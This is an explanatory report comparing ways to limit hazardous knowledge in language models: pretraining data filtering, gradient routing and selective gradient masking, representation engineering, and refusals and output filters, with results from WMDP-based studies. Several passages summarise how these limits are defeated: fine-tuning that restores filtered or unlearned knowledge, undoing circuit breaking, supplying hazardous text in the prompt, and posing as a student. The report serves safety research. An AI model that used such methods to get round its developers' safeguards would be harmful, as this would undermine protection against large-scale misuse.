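# Limiting hazardous capabilities in AI models: data curation, compartmentalisation, representation engineering and output filtering compared

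## What it means to limit a capability, and how methods are judged

A large language model is a program that produces text one fragment at a time, and it gets its abilities from training on an enormous body of writing. Some of that writing contains dual-use knowledge, such as virology that applies to both vaccines and weapons, or an understanding of computer networks that helps people both defend them and break into them. A model that learns this material may acquire a hazardous capability, meaning an ability that could seriously help someone cause large-scale harm. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

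Developers can limit such a capability in four ways. They can leave the hazardous material out of training (data curation). They can train on it but confine what the model learns from it to parts they can later switch off or delete (data compartmentalisation). They can alter the internal signals a trained model uses to handle the subject (representation engineering). Or they can leave the knowledge in place and control what the model says, by training it to refuse or by putting filters around it (output-level methods).

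### From training data to a deployed model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer gathers text, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and has the model predict each next token. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that its predictions improve slightly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection AI, 2026) describes Beam, a model with about 501 billion weights that was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens.

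After pretraining, the developer post-trains the model on smaller sets of examples, and on rewards for good answers, until it follows instructions, completes tasks and refuses certain requests. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes pretraining as giving a model its capabilities more or less indiscriminately, and post-training as only drawing them out in a usable form. If that is right, developers add post-training safeguards after the model has already acquired the hazardous knowledge.

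Deployment is the last stage. A developer may run the model on its own servers and sell access (a hosted model) or, as with Beam, publish the weights for anyone to download (an open-weight model).

Data curation happens before training. Its most common form is filtering, in which automatic classifiers flag material on a hazardous subject and the developer discards it. Data compartmentalisation also starts with labelled data, but the developer keeps the flagged material and controls which weights it can change during pretraining. The main technique is gradient routing. The weights reserved for one category of data form a module, and setting them to zero, called ablation, removes the module's contribution. Representation engineering usually starts from a pretrained model. It changes activations, the intermediate values a model computes between reading a prompt and producing a reply, either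 by shifting them while the model runs or by training the weights to produce different ones. Output-level methods come last. Developers use refusal training during post-training and filter the model's inputs and outputs during deployment.

*Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026), which argues that developers should pursue capability control as a goal separate from alignment, divides the same sequence into three layers. Data-based control shapes what a model trains on, learning-based control changes its weights or representations, and system-based control puts guardrails around the deployed product's inputs, outputs and actions. The paper argues for separating capability control from alignment because alignment depends on context, whereas some capabilities call for a hard limit in any context. For example, a request that is fine from a student may be dangerous from someone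 else, and people exploit this by posing as students. The three layers do not correspond exactly to the four approaches. Data curation is data-based and representation engineering is learning-based, but output-level methods fall into two layers, since refusal training changes weights and filters do not. Compartmentalisation also spans two layers, because it needs both labelled data and a modified training procedure.

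The term compartmentalisation comes from work on AI governance. *Examining Data Compartmentalization for AI Governance*, a 2024 workshop paper by Mitchell, Triantafillou and Kairouz, addresses the problem that training combines a vast corpus into one set of weights, which leaves little control over how particular examples are used. It proposes compartmentalisation, the division of data into semantically meaningful groups, as a common framework for several existing techniques. The groups could differ in risk level, permitted uses and expiry date, and the division might also help trace outputs back to data. Hazardous knowledge is one of several applications in the paper, which offers hypotheses and open questions about how well the techniques suit policy aims.

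### Removal and suppression

Suppose someone asks two models how a certain virus lies dormant in human nerve cells, and both decline to answer. The first model's developer included virology in pretraining, then trained the model to refuse such questions. The second model's developer left virology out, so the model doesn't know the answer. The user sees no difference. But if somebody trains both models a little further on ordinary virology text, the first will probably start answering almost at once, because it already has the knowledge, while the second has to learn the subject from that text.

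A capability can be limited by suppression, where the knowledge stays in the weights but something keeps it from showing, or by removal, where the model lacks the knowledge. Siddiqui and colleagues class system-level guardrails as suppression by design, along with steering a model's activations while it runs, because steering leaves the weights unchanged. They also put training on demonstrations and human preferences, the usual sources of refusals, mainly under suppression. Data-based methods and some forms of unlearning (further training meant to erase a subject from a finished model) may achieve removal, though the same paper cites evidence that unlearned knowledge can leave traces and come back. Compartmentalisation only suppresses knowledge if the provider switches a module off but keeps it on its servers, whereas deleting the module before releasing the weights removes whatever was confined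 to it.

Removing knowledge from a model can leave its general ability to read and reason intact. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on data from which they had filtered text related to biological threats. They found that the models lacked the facts but could still use such information when someone supplied it in the prompt.

No one can yet certify that a capability is absent rather than well hidden. Siddiqui and colleagues list this among the field's open problems. Researchers can instead try to bring the capability back and report how much effort that took, so in practice the distinction between removal and suppression is a matter of degree.

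### Who might try to restore the capability

How much effort someone can apply depends on the access they have, and three situations cover most of the cases.

A user of a hosted model sends and receives text. The provider holds the weights, can inspect the traffic and can block an account. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversary in this position who sees output tokens and their probabilities but none of the model's internal activations.

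Some providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, that is, train it further on their own data. These customers never hold the weights but can change them, and might weaken the model's refusals or put hazardous knowledge back in. Because the provider serves the fine-tuned model, it can still intervene after the customer's training. Li and colleagues suggest that it could apply unlearning then, before the model goes back into use.

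Anyone who holds a model's weights, whether by downloading an open-weight model or stealing a closed one, can delete every filter, alter any weight and train the model for as long as they can afford, with no one watching. Changing the weights to restore a capability the developer limited is called tampering. O'Brien and colleagues call this freedom to modify the model the defining challenge of open-weight safety, and no developer can recall copies already in circulation. For this reason, Siddiqui and colleagues think controlling the training data is the most robust defence for open-weight models.

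Legitimate users such as virologists and security professionals may need the capabilities that a provider wants to withhold from the public. Li and colleagues propose serving a restricted model to everyday users and an unrestricted one to approved users. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) calls the set of capabilities in each such version of a model a capability profile. For example, one profile might include virology but not cybersecurity.

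### Loss and compute ratio

Researchers use "forget domain" for the subject a model should not know and "retain domain" for everything it should keep. They usually measure how much a model knows about each by its loss on a test text. For each token in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, and one that always gave it one twentieth would have a loss of about 3. Lower loss means better prediction, so a developer wants low loss on the retain domain and high loss on the forget domain.

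Raw differences in loss are misleading, however, because the same reduction takes more computing when loss is already low. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, point out that bringing loss down from 10 to 9 takes far less computing than bringing it down from 3 to 2. The difference is large because loss typically falls as a small power of the amount of training. With an exponent of 0.1, chosen here only for illustration, going from 10 to 9 multiplies the total training required by about three, and going from 3 to 2 multiplies it by nearly sixty.

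The compute ratio corrects for this by converting loss into an equivalent amount of training. Roland and colleagues first train a baseline model on all the data, including the hazardous material, and record its loss on each domain about a hundred times during training. For each domain, they fit the curve L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α) to these points, where s is the number of training steps and A, s₀ and α are constants. Inverting the curve gives the step at which the baseline reached any given loss. Another model's compute ratio is the step that matches its loss divided by the step that matches the baseline's final loss. A ratio of 1 means that the model predicts the domain as well as the fully trained baseline, and a ratio near 0 means that it predicts no better than the baseline did at the start of training.

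One of their experiments used short children's stories sorted by topic. A model whose training data included stories about alien encounters but none about deadlines scored 0.99 on alien encounters and 0.65 on deadlines. The score of 0.65 means that the model was about as good at deadline stories as the baseline was after 65% of its training. A model with a separate module for each topic scored 0.61 on deadlines after the researchers ablated its deadline module.

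A model that never trained on a topic can still get almost two thirds of the way to learning it. Roland and colleagues suspect this is because, in small models, most of the improvement on any topic comes from general command of the language, which a model can learn just as well from the other stories. At larger scales the gap can be much wider. Rathi and Radford filtered medical text out of pretraining for models of up to 1.8 billion parameters (weights) and report a 7,000-fold slowdown on medicine. An unfiltered model could match the filtered one with about one seven-thousandth of the compute, a ratio of roughly 0.00014. The two studies fit their baseline curves differently and use different text, and the story models had only 26 million parameters, so compute ratios support comparisons within a study much better than between studies.

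### Optimality, efficiency and effectiveness

Optimality is how much useful ability a method keeps for a given reduction in hazardous ability. Shilov and colleagues plot forget loss against retain loss, and the better method has the higher forget loss at the same retain loss. No method can score perfectly on both, because predicting virology text depends partly on knowing ordinary English and biology. The sensible reference point is therefore a model trained from scratch without the hazardous data. That reference point still depends on how the developer defines the forget domain, and there may be no clear boundary where hazardous and useful knowledge overlap heavily.

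Efficiency covers the extra computing needed for training, the extra computing needed every time the model runs, and the resources needed for each additional capability profile. The last can be the largest. A developer who relies only on filtering training data has to train a separate model for every profile, so in the five-profile comparison by Roland and colleagues, filtering took five times the training compute of a single run. Four hazardous domains, each either on or off, give sixteen possible profiles. An output filter adds little or no computing to training but requires extra computing for every query.

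Effectiveness is how far the capability falls, both in ordinary use and when someone deliberately tries to restore it. Roland and colleagues measure the second part by fine-tuning each model on a fixed sample of forget-domain text, about half a million tokens in their larger experiments, and then taking the compute ratio again at the point where the model does best. A ratio that is low before fine-tuning and high afterwards indicates suppression. They saw that pattern with MaxEnt, an unlearning method, where fine-tuning undid most of the apparent forgetting. But the result depends on how much data and computing the attacker uses, so a claim that a limit "holds" means little without those figures. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on up to 300 million tokens, about 600 times as many, and Roland and colleagues expect even filtered models to recover partly under a strong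 enough attack.

Loss is an imperfect measure of capability. A few very badly predicted tokens can inflate the average, so Shilov and colleagues also checked the loss token by token. Rathi and Radford warn that loss can make a method look more effective than it is when the method intervenes directly on the training loss, and they also tested their largest models with medical exam questions and free-form answers. They used medicine as a substitute forget domain because they lacked the resources to train models large enough to show real dangerous capabilities.

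### The WMDP test and what it can show

The standard public test of hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. The version that Li and colleagues published has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, each with four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

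The questions are a proxy because a public list of truly dangerous questions and answers would itself be a hazard. The question writers instead chose knowledge that precedes, is closely related to, or forms part of the dangerous kind, and experts removed anything sensitive. Li and colleagues had some evidence that the substitution works. They withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and two models scored about the same on these as on the public set, both before and after unlearning. This evidence is encouraging but limited, since it covers only two models and multiple-choice questions.

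A low score is more informative than a high one, because a model that cannot answer the questions probably lacks knowledge an attacker would need, while a model that answers them all may still be unable to turn the facts into a working sequence of steps. Reflection AI likewise cautions that Beam's chemistry results come from a forced-choice knowledge test, which does not directly establish an ability to assist misuse. High scores have also become common. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists four open-weight models that score between 78% and 86% on the biology questions and between 65% and 77% on chemistry.

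The multiple-choice format can also inflate scores. O'Brien and colleagues found that models could guess some biology answers from the wording of the options alone, and they built a more robust subset of 868 of the original 1,273 questions. Refusals can make scores too low. In the Code World Model comparison, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b declined 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry questions, too few to matter much, but a model trained to decline the whole subject could score very low while retaining all of its knowledge.

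## The case for leaving hazardous data out of training

The basic case for data curation is that nobody can talk a model into revealing something it never learned, whereas methods such as refusal training only suppress knowledge the model still has. O'Brien and colleagues, at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, argue that a model that does not know how to make a bomb is of little use to a bomb-maker, even if it never refuses a question.

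The argument also assumes that developers cannot reliably remove knowledge after training. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, turned to filtering at Anthropic partly because unlearning methods struggled to erase harmful content without impairing other abilities. A second assumption is that a model learns specialised facts from a small part of its training data, so a developer can drop that part and lose little else.

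If that is right, the case for filtering applies to knowledge but probably not to behaviour. A model can learn rudeness, or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, from all kinds of text. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another research group, one of them trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful material. The filtered model was only slightly harder to retrain to comply with harmful requests, and one type of prompt attack worked considerably better on it than on the unfiltered model.

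### Filtering a corpus and building one

Filtering starts with a large general corpus. A developer could instead start from the abilities it wants and assemble text that teaches them. Researchers have worked on this approach mainly to make models better or cheaper to train. Chen and colleagues mention methods that estimate which pretraining documents help most with a given task, and others that use a model to grade documents for quality. For safety, the main difference is that a hazardous document nobody recognises stays in a filtered corpus by default, but would enter a purpose-built corpus only if it looked useful for one of the chosen abilities.

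In practice, developers both select and filter their data. O'Brien and colleagues built the last 50 billion tokens of their training data from 50% web pages, 23% academic papers, 17% instruction-following examples, 7% Wikipedia and small amounts of other data. They included more science than usual so that an unfiltered model would do well on the WMDP biology questions and there would be a capability for filtering to prevent. Rathi and Radford trained on a selection of educational web pages because even their larger models did poorly on medical tests after training on the general version. Both teams then filtered the data they had selected, and the experiments described here test that filtering.

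Commercial developers have published much less about their filters. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several companies mentioned filtering harmful content, but none gave precise details of what it had removed, how much, or with what effect. The November 2026 report on Beam is more specific about the categories. Reflection AI removed sexual content and unnecessary personal data, and plans to add detection tailored to individual harms.

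### From blocklist to trained model

O'Brien and colleagues give the most detailed public account of a filter for hazardous knowledge. They tried to keep biology related to biological threats out of otherwise normal models. They started with two collections of papers from the WMDP team, one of 24,453 papers on the subjects behind WMDP's biology questions and one of 66,360 papers on general biology.

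The first stage used a blocklist. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, extract scientific terms from 15,231 of the hazardous papers, then check that each term on its own was relevant to biological risk. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in hazardous papers, which left 6,178 terms. A simple program then searched every training document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them stayed in the corpus without further review. These made up 91.58% of the 410 million web documents intended for the main stage of pretraining.

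A keyword search cannot distinguish a news story about a vaccine from a paper on how a virus spreads, so the full pipeline sends flagged documents to a classifier. The researchers built the classifier by fine-tuning ModernBERT-Large, a small language model suited to sorting text, on about 198,000 labelled documents. Most web pages look nothing like scientific papers, so the researchers had a model rewrite papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles, and added about 75,000 web documents that Llama had labelled. The classifier estimates the probability that each stretch of a document is hazardous, and the pipeline discards the document if any stretch scores above about 1%. The researchers chose this threshold because they preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

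Discarding so many documents would also reduce the amount of general science in the training data. In the final stage of training, the researchers therefore replaced the discarded documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared. They also repeated a little of the remaining text so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

They then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each for about five days on 128 high-end processors. The models had identical architecture and settings, so any difference between them should come from the data. Their "strong filter" used only the blocklist throughout and removed 8.42% of documents from the main stage and 9.36% from the final one. The "weak filter" used only the blocklist in the main stage but added the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96% of documents.

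Filtering took very little computing. The version that used the most ran the classifier in both stages and added 0.83% to the computing needed to train one model. About half of that went on generating synthetic examples for the classifier, and this amount need not rise with model size.

### How much harmless text a filter removes

On a test set, the blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous documents (its recall), and 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous (its precision). It therefore seems to discard slightly more than one harmless document for every hazardous one.

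It almost certainly discards far more than that. Precision depends on the base rate, the share of documents that are hazardous, which was 36% in the test set. Nobody knows the true share for the web corpus, but when O'Brien and colleagues raised the classifier's threshold to 50%, the pipeline flagged only 0.94% of documents. Using that figure as a rough estimate of the base rate in the main corpus gives the following result.

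| Quantity | Calculation | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus | | 410 million |
| Hazardous | 0.94% of the corpus | 3.85 million |
| Hazardous and caught | 98% of the hazardous documents | 3.78 million |
| Hazardous and missed | 2% of the hazardous documents | 77,000 |
| Flagged by the blocklist | 8.42% of the corpus | 34.5 million |
| Harmless but flagged | 34.5 million minus 3.78 million | 30.7 million |

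On these figures, the blocklist's precision is about 11%, meaning it removes about eight harmless documents for every hazardous one. At 44% precision, it would have removed 4.8 million harmless documents instead of 30.7 million.

The 77,000 missed documents are a tiny fraction of the corpus, but they may still matter. At the corpus's average length, they would hold about 94 million tokens, while the researchers used roughly 150 million tokens of distinct text when they later tried to teach their filtered models the subject. A model might learn much less from the missed text because it would be scattered among 500 billion other tokens. But the 98% recall comes from a test set built largely from scientific papers and rewrites of them, so the blocklist may miss more of the hazardous material that other sources word differently.

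Adding the classifier reduces the loss of harmless text. In the final stage of training, it cleared nearly half of what the blocklist had flagged. It also lets through some hazardous documents that the blocklist alone would have removed. A developer has to balance the two errors according to how much the lost text matters to the finished model.

### What the filtered models knew

It seems to have mattered surprisingly little. The table gives the scores O'Brien and colleagues report for three of their models. The robust questions are the 868 that models could not reliably guess from the answer options alone. In the separate-answer test, the model gets each option separately, and the one it gives the highest probability counts as its answer. Random guessing scores about 25% on all three hazardous-knowledge tests. MMLU is an exam covering 57 subjects, and the last column averages its score with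 those from three tests of common sense and reading.

| Model | All WMDP biology | Robust questions | Separate answers | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Strong filter | 39.91% | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |

On the separate-answer test, both filters lowered the model's score to about the level of guessing. On the robust questions, the weak filter halved the unfiltered model's margin over guessing, from 18 percentage points to 9. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by less than two points, and the weak filter barely lowered it. The researchers concluded that removing too little is probably a more common problem than removing too much.

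Another experiment tested whether the filtered models scored lower only because they had less practice at multiple-choice questions. Extra training on about 99,000 practice documents raised the robust score of both the unfiltered and the weakly filtered model by around two points, so the gap between them remained.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the unfiltered model also had limited knowledge. The team stopped training it once it scored above 50% on the public biology questions, while Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, scores 72%. A more capable model might infer more of the missing material from the general biology left in its training data.

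The researchers also tried teaching the models false information. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers with incorrect facts, then added the rewritten papers to the final stage of training. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised scores on the hazardous questions. They suspect that biology-related text helped the models guess better, and that errors introduced one document at a time were too inconsistent to teach a coherent set of false beliefs.

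### Retraining and supplied information

To test whether the effect of filtering would last, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the hazardous papers for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. None of the ten earlier studies they list had gone beyond 3,000 steps. The filtered models improved but still scored noticeably below the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking, which alters a trained model's internal representations, failed after a small amount of the same training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to undo circuit breaking, but it did not change the filtered models' scores.

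This attack is modest in absolute terms, taking about 17 hours on two processors, and the researchers accept that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training text to be the real obstacle, and note that the WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000 to produce. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute that the filtered models held out because they lacked the information. Within 293 updates, they brought the released strong-filter model to 69.3% accuracy on the questions they trained it on, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model.

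Filtering failed more clearly when the information came in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues made 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of hazardous papers and asked each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but close to the unfiltered model with it. This matters for any model that can search the web, although the researchers point out that a person with the same search tool could look up the material directly. They recommend combining filtering with other safeguards. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstracts, at least until someone also fine-tuned it.

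### A good classifier can still make a poor filter

In Anthropic's experiment, Chen and colleagues compared six ways of detecting text related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from matching a list of names to asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether a document broke a set of written rules. They scored the methods by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 0.96, but running it over a whole pretraining corpus would have cost too much. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, reached 0.94.

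The team used the small model to scan the corpus, then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on the same number of unfiltered examples. At the chosen threshold, the filtered model answered 30.8% of WMDP questions correctly, compared with 33.7% for the unfiltered model, so filtering removed a third of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. The team found no significant drop on general knowledge, code or prose. Results in mathematics were noisy, and filtering helped at some thresholds and hurt at others.

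The researchers also tried using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to recheck documents the small model had flagged, which should have made the filter more precise. This method had the best F1 score, but the resulting model unexpectedly did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained without filtering. The researchers think the test documents may explain this. They had no labelled data, so they generated the documents with a language model, and real web pages may look quite different. Judging a filter only by its score on a test set could therefore badly mislead a developer. The surest check is to train a model on the filtered data and test its knowledge.

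The experiment supports filtering, but not very strongly. Even the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above guessing, Anthropic describes the model's size only as medium, and the team left resistance to fine-tuning for future work.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Filters discard some harmless text even when they correctly flag a document. Rathi and Radford chose medicine as the domain to forget and biology as the closest subject to keep. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were about medicine. Filtering whole documents also leaves many medical passages behind, because only about 23% of all documents contained no medical tokens.

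One proposal is to filter individual tokens, in this case medical ones. Loss masking lets the model read these tokens as context but does not train it to predict them. Removal also replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

This requires a label for every token, and whether a word like "virus" is medical depends on the words around it. To produce the labels, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features that people can often interpret. They applied it to Google's Gemma 2 9B and found 600 features related to medicine. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these, and extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. Running a model of that size over a whole corpus would take too much compute, so they used the labels to train a classifier based on a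 much smaller model of 224 million parameters.

To compare the two kinds of filtering, they trained 521-million-parameter models on data with between 3% and 50% of all tokens removed. At the same loss on medical text, the models trained with token filtering consistently had lower loss on biology, meaning they retained more useful knowledge for the same reduction in unwanted knowledge.

The researchers trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and both kinds of filtering set the larger models further back relative to unfiltered ones. At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering had the same effect on medical loss as cutting the training compute about 30-fold, while token removal produced the 7,000-fold slowdown mentioned earlier.

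In other tests, the largest models likewise scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable drop in non-biological subjects, although token filtering slightly reduced their biology scores. Token-filtered models answered everyday health questions with fluent nonsense. One attributed botulism, a form of food poisoning, to bullying, peer pressure and social media.

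Token removal seemed to help a model learn refusal, despite the possible worry that a model has to know a subject to recognise which questions to refuse. After the same refusal training, the model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The document-filtered model did badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

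### What the trend with scale leaves out

These results measure how far behind a filtered model starts, but not how quickly it can catch up. In November 2026, Glarou and Jaggi repeated the medical experiment in *DETER* with models of up to about one billion parameters. At the largest size, a document-filtered model matched the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers after only 0.10 million tokens of fine-tuning, and a token-filtered model after 0.23 million. The number for document filtering did not rise with model size; the smallest model, with 113 million parameters, needed 0.13 million tokens.

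This is very different from the 305 million tokens that the 6.9-billion-parameter models withstood, but the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts text similar to what it has just trained on, and a model can probably improve at that by picking up vocabulary and style. The earlier study tested whether models could answer questions written by experts. Neither figure shows how much text someone would need to restore a capability that could do real harm.

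After every 50 ordinary training steps, Glarou and Jaggi also took one step that made the model worse at predicting a selection of the medical documents they had filtered out. At one billion parameters, this raised the amount of fine-tuning needed about twentyfold, from 0.10 million tokens with filtering alone to 2.09 million, with little effect on the model's general loss. However, 2.09 million tokens is still only 0.01% of the number used in pretraining.

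### Restoring the subject for vetted users

Filtering appears to give a developer one model with one fixed set of abilities, so a vaccine researcher gets a model with the same gaps in its knowledge as everyone else. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), a study of models trained on protein sequences, makes this point by describing a rival technique that can produce two models, one of which has the dual-use capability and could be made available only to trusted users.

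But a developer can also get two models from filtering, by releasing the filtered model to the public and training a copy further on the removed text for vetted users. Rathi and Radford suggest this for closed models, and argue that the second model would not need to be trained from scratch. They base this on their finding that filtering was about ten times less effective when it began 40% of the way through training than when it began at the start. This evidence is fairly indirect, because the model in that experiment saw the hazardous material early in training, while the proposed second model would see it at the end.

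The fine-tuning experiments provide more direct evidence. The filtered models learned the missing subject, though perhaps not quickly enough for an expert's purposes, since the 6.9-billion-parameter models still lagged behind the unfiltered one after 305 million tokens. However, that is less than 0.06% of the text used to pretrain them, and a developer could easily pay to train on many times more.

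If the developer can easily teach the model the removed subject, an attacker may be able to as well. This hardly matters for a hosted model, but with an open-weight model, the developer's main advantage is that it already has the removed text, sorted and labelled, while an attacker would have to collect it. O'Brien and colleagues released their models but withheld the documents they had filtered out.

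O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could also serve vetted users without further training, by connecting a filtered model to a database of dual-use literature that only those users can access. This uses the same weakness that the abstracts exposed. It may suit someone who needs to look up particular findings, but it is less clear whether it would be enough for a working virologist, because the test only asked the models to answer questions about an abstract they were given.

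Both options become harder to manage as the number of hazardous subjects grows. A database can have separate permissions for each subject, but retraining requires the developer to train, test and store a separate copy of the model for every capability profile. The developer can make each copy by continuing training instead of doing a complete run.

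## The case for confining hazardous knowledge to removable parts of a model

With filtering, a developer has to decide before training what every user of the model will be able to do. Data compartmentalisation keeps the hazardous text and lets the developer choose after training which modules each class of user gets.

Proponents expect compartmentalisation to need only one training run where filtering would need many. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls those repeated runs prohibitively expensive for the largest models. Proponents also expect labelling mistakes to do less damage. If labelling misses a hazardous document, much of what the model learns from it may still end up in the removable weights, whereas with filtering it would all stay in the model.

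### Separate experts for separate data

Since the 1970s, computer security has held that a system should be able to grant or revoke a right for one person without changing it for anyone else, according to *Capability-Gated Language Models* (Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata, 2026). Research on information-flow control in the same decade worked out how several restrictions on one person should combine. Such per-user control is hard to apply to a language model because every request goes through the same weights.

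One solution is to train a separate part of the model on each body of data, then load only the parts a user is allowed to use. Leaving out a part removes what it learned. DEMix, a design from 2021, gives each subject its own expert, a block of weights in every layer that runs only on that subject's text. FlexOlmo, from 2025, also uses separate experts for different data sources.

The weakness is that the experts learn little from one another's data. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) object in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* that this gives up the benefits of training on diverse text, and that the number of weights grows with the number of sources. When Roland and colleagues tried DEMix on children's stories, its compute ratio was only 0.25 on general stories and 0.18 on the special topics it was meant to keep. They blame the lack of a large shared part. Each expert had to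 learn basic language separately, and the experts for special topics had few stories to learn it from.

### What masking a gradient does

Gradient routing keeps a large shared part of the model and controls which weights each text can change. After each batch of text, the training program calculates the gradient, a list of values showing how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. If the gradient value for a weight is 2, a small increase in that weight would raise the loss by about twice that increase, so the program reduces the weight. With a step size of 0.01, the simplest update rule would reduce it by 0.02. Masking changes some of the gradient values before the update. If the program replaces the 2 with 0, the batch has no effect on that weight.

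Without masks, a virology paper slightly changes weights throughout the model, and nobody can later separate its effects from those of everything else. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let the developer choose a different mask for each kind of data. Training programs calculate gradients by starting from the loss and working backwards through the network. The method multiplies the signal on each connection by a number α that depends on the data:

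D(v) = Σ α(v,u) · D(u) · ∂u/∂v

Here v is a point in the network, the sum runs over the points u that v feeds into, and D is the resulting gradient. Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting an α to 0 blocks learning through that connection. The masks affect only what the model learns from a text, so it can still use everything it has learned about English and biology to predict the next word of a virology paper.

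In an early demonstration, Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct the images. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of these numbers and 5 to 9 to the other. They then trained a second decoder that received only the half reserved for 5 to 9. It could reconstruct those digits, but it produced nearly the same output for every digit from 0 to 4.

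### Why mislabelled text still collects in the reserved weights

Cloud and colleagues argue that routing a narrow set of labelled examples also captures related material that nobody labelled, an effect they call absorption. This is their reply to the objection that a developer with good enough labels for routing could simply use them to filter the training data.

In one experiment, researchers trained a 303-million-parameter language model on educational web pages. Whenever the next word was "California", they let the gradient pass through only one of the many dimensions of the activations in the middle layers. After training, "California" was the word most closely associated with that dimension, as intended. The next closest words included Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida and Sacramento, even though the researchers had not restricted the gradient for any of them.

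This probably happens because the reserved weights have already learned to predict virology from labelled papers. If they are active when the model trains on an unlabelled virology paper, they predict part of it correctly, which leaves less error for the shared weights to correct. The reserved weights are also well placed to reduce the remaining error, so they learn more from the paper and become still better at the subject. A filtered model has no reserved weights, so its shared weights learn from every document the filter missed.

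Shilov and colleagues tested for this effect directly. They took a model trained with correct labels, removed the masks, and measured how strongly new examples would change each group of weights. Forget-domain text changed the reserved weights much more than other text did, as absorption predicts, but it changed the shared weights almost as much as ordinary text did. This is hard to reconcile with the shared weights seeming to learn so little of the forget domain, and the researchers suggest that the direction of the changes may matter as well as their size. Absorption has appeared in several experiments, but nobody has fully explained it.

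Cloud and colleagues also tested whether the effect was strong enough for removal to work. They chose children's stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands, about 20% of the data, as the material to be forgotten. They added neurons to a 28-million-parameter model, routed selected words from those stories to the new neurons, and deleted these neurons after training. When only some of the stories had labels, this removed the subject better than filtering did.

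### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov and colleagues turned this idea into a simpler procedure, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). Each layer of a typical language model has attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and a larger block called an MLP, which processes each token separately. The developer reserves a few heads and a few of the MLP's hidden units in every layer for the forget domain. The weights of these heads and units are the forget weights, and all others are retain weights.

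A classifier then sorts the training text into three groups, and the program treats each group differently.

| Training text | Weights used to predict | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently labelled as forget domain | All | Forget weights only |
| Confidently labelled as retain domain | Retain weights only | Retain weights only |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | All | All |

After training, the developer sets the forget weights to zero. The second group prepares the model for this ablation by training it on ordinary text without the forget weights. This group can be small. In the Wikipedia experiment below, it contained only 10% of the non-biology text, and the other 90% went into the unlabelled group.

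SGTM differs from the earlier method mainly in where it applies the mask. Cloud and colleagues blocked the gradient at the activations, which also cut off the learning signal to earlier layers. SGTM calculates the whole gradient as usual, then discards the values for the protected weights. The difference was large on Wikipedia, where the earlier method finished training with losses that a lightly filtered model reached about 20% of the way through its training.

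### Removing a language

The first test of SGTM used a collection of simple children's stories in English and a Spanish translation of all of them. Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on 1.2 billion tokens of both, with Spanish as the forget domain. They knew the correct label for every story, so they could control the amount of label noise exactly by moving Spanish stories into the unlabelled group.

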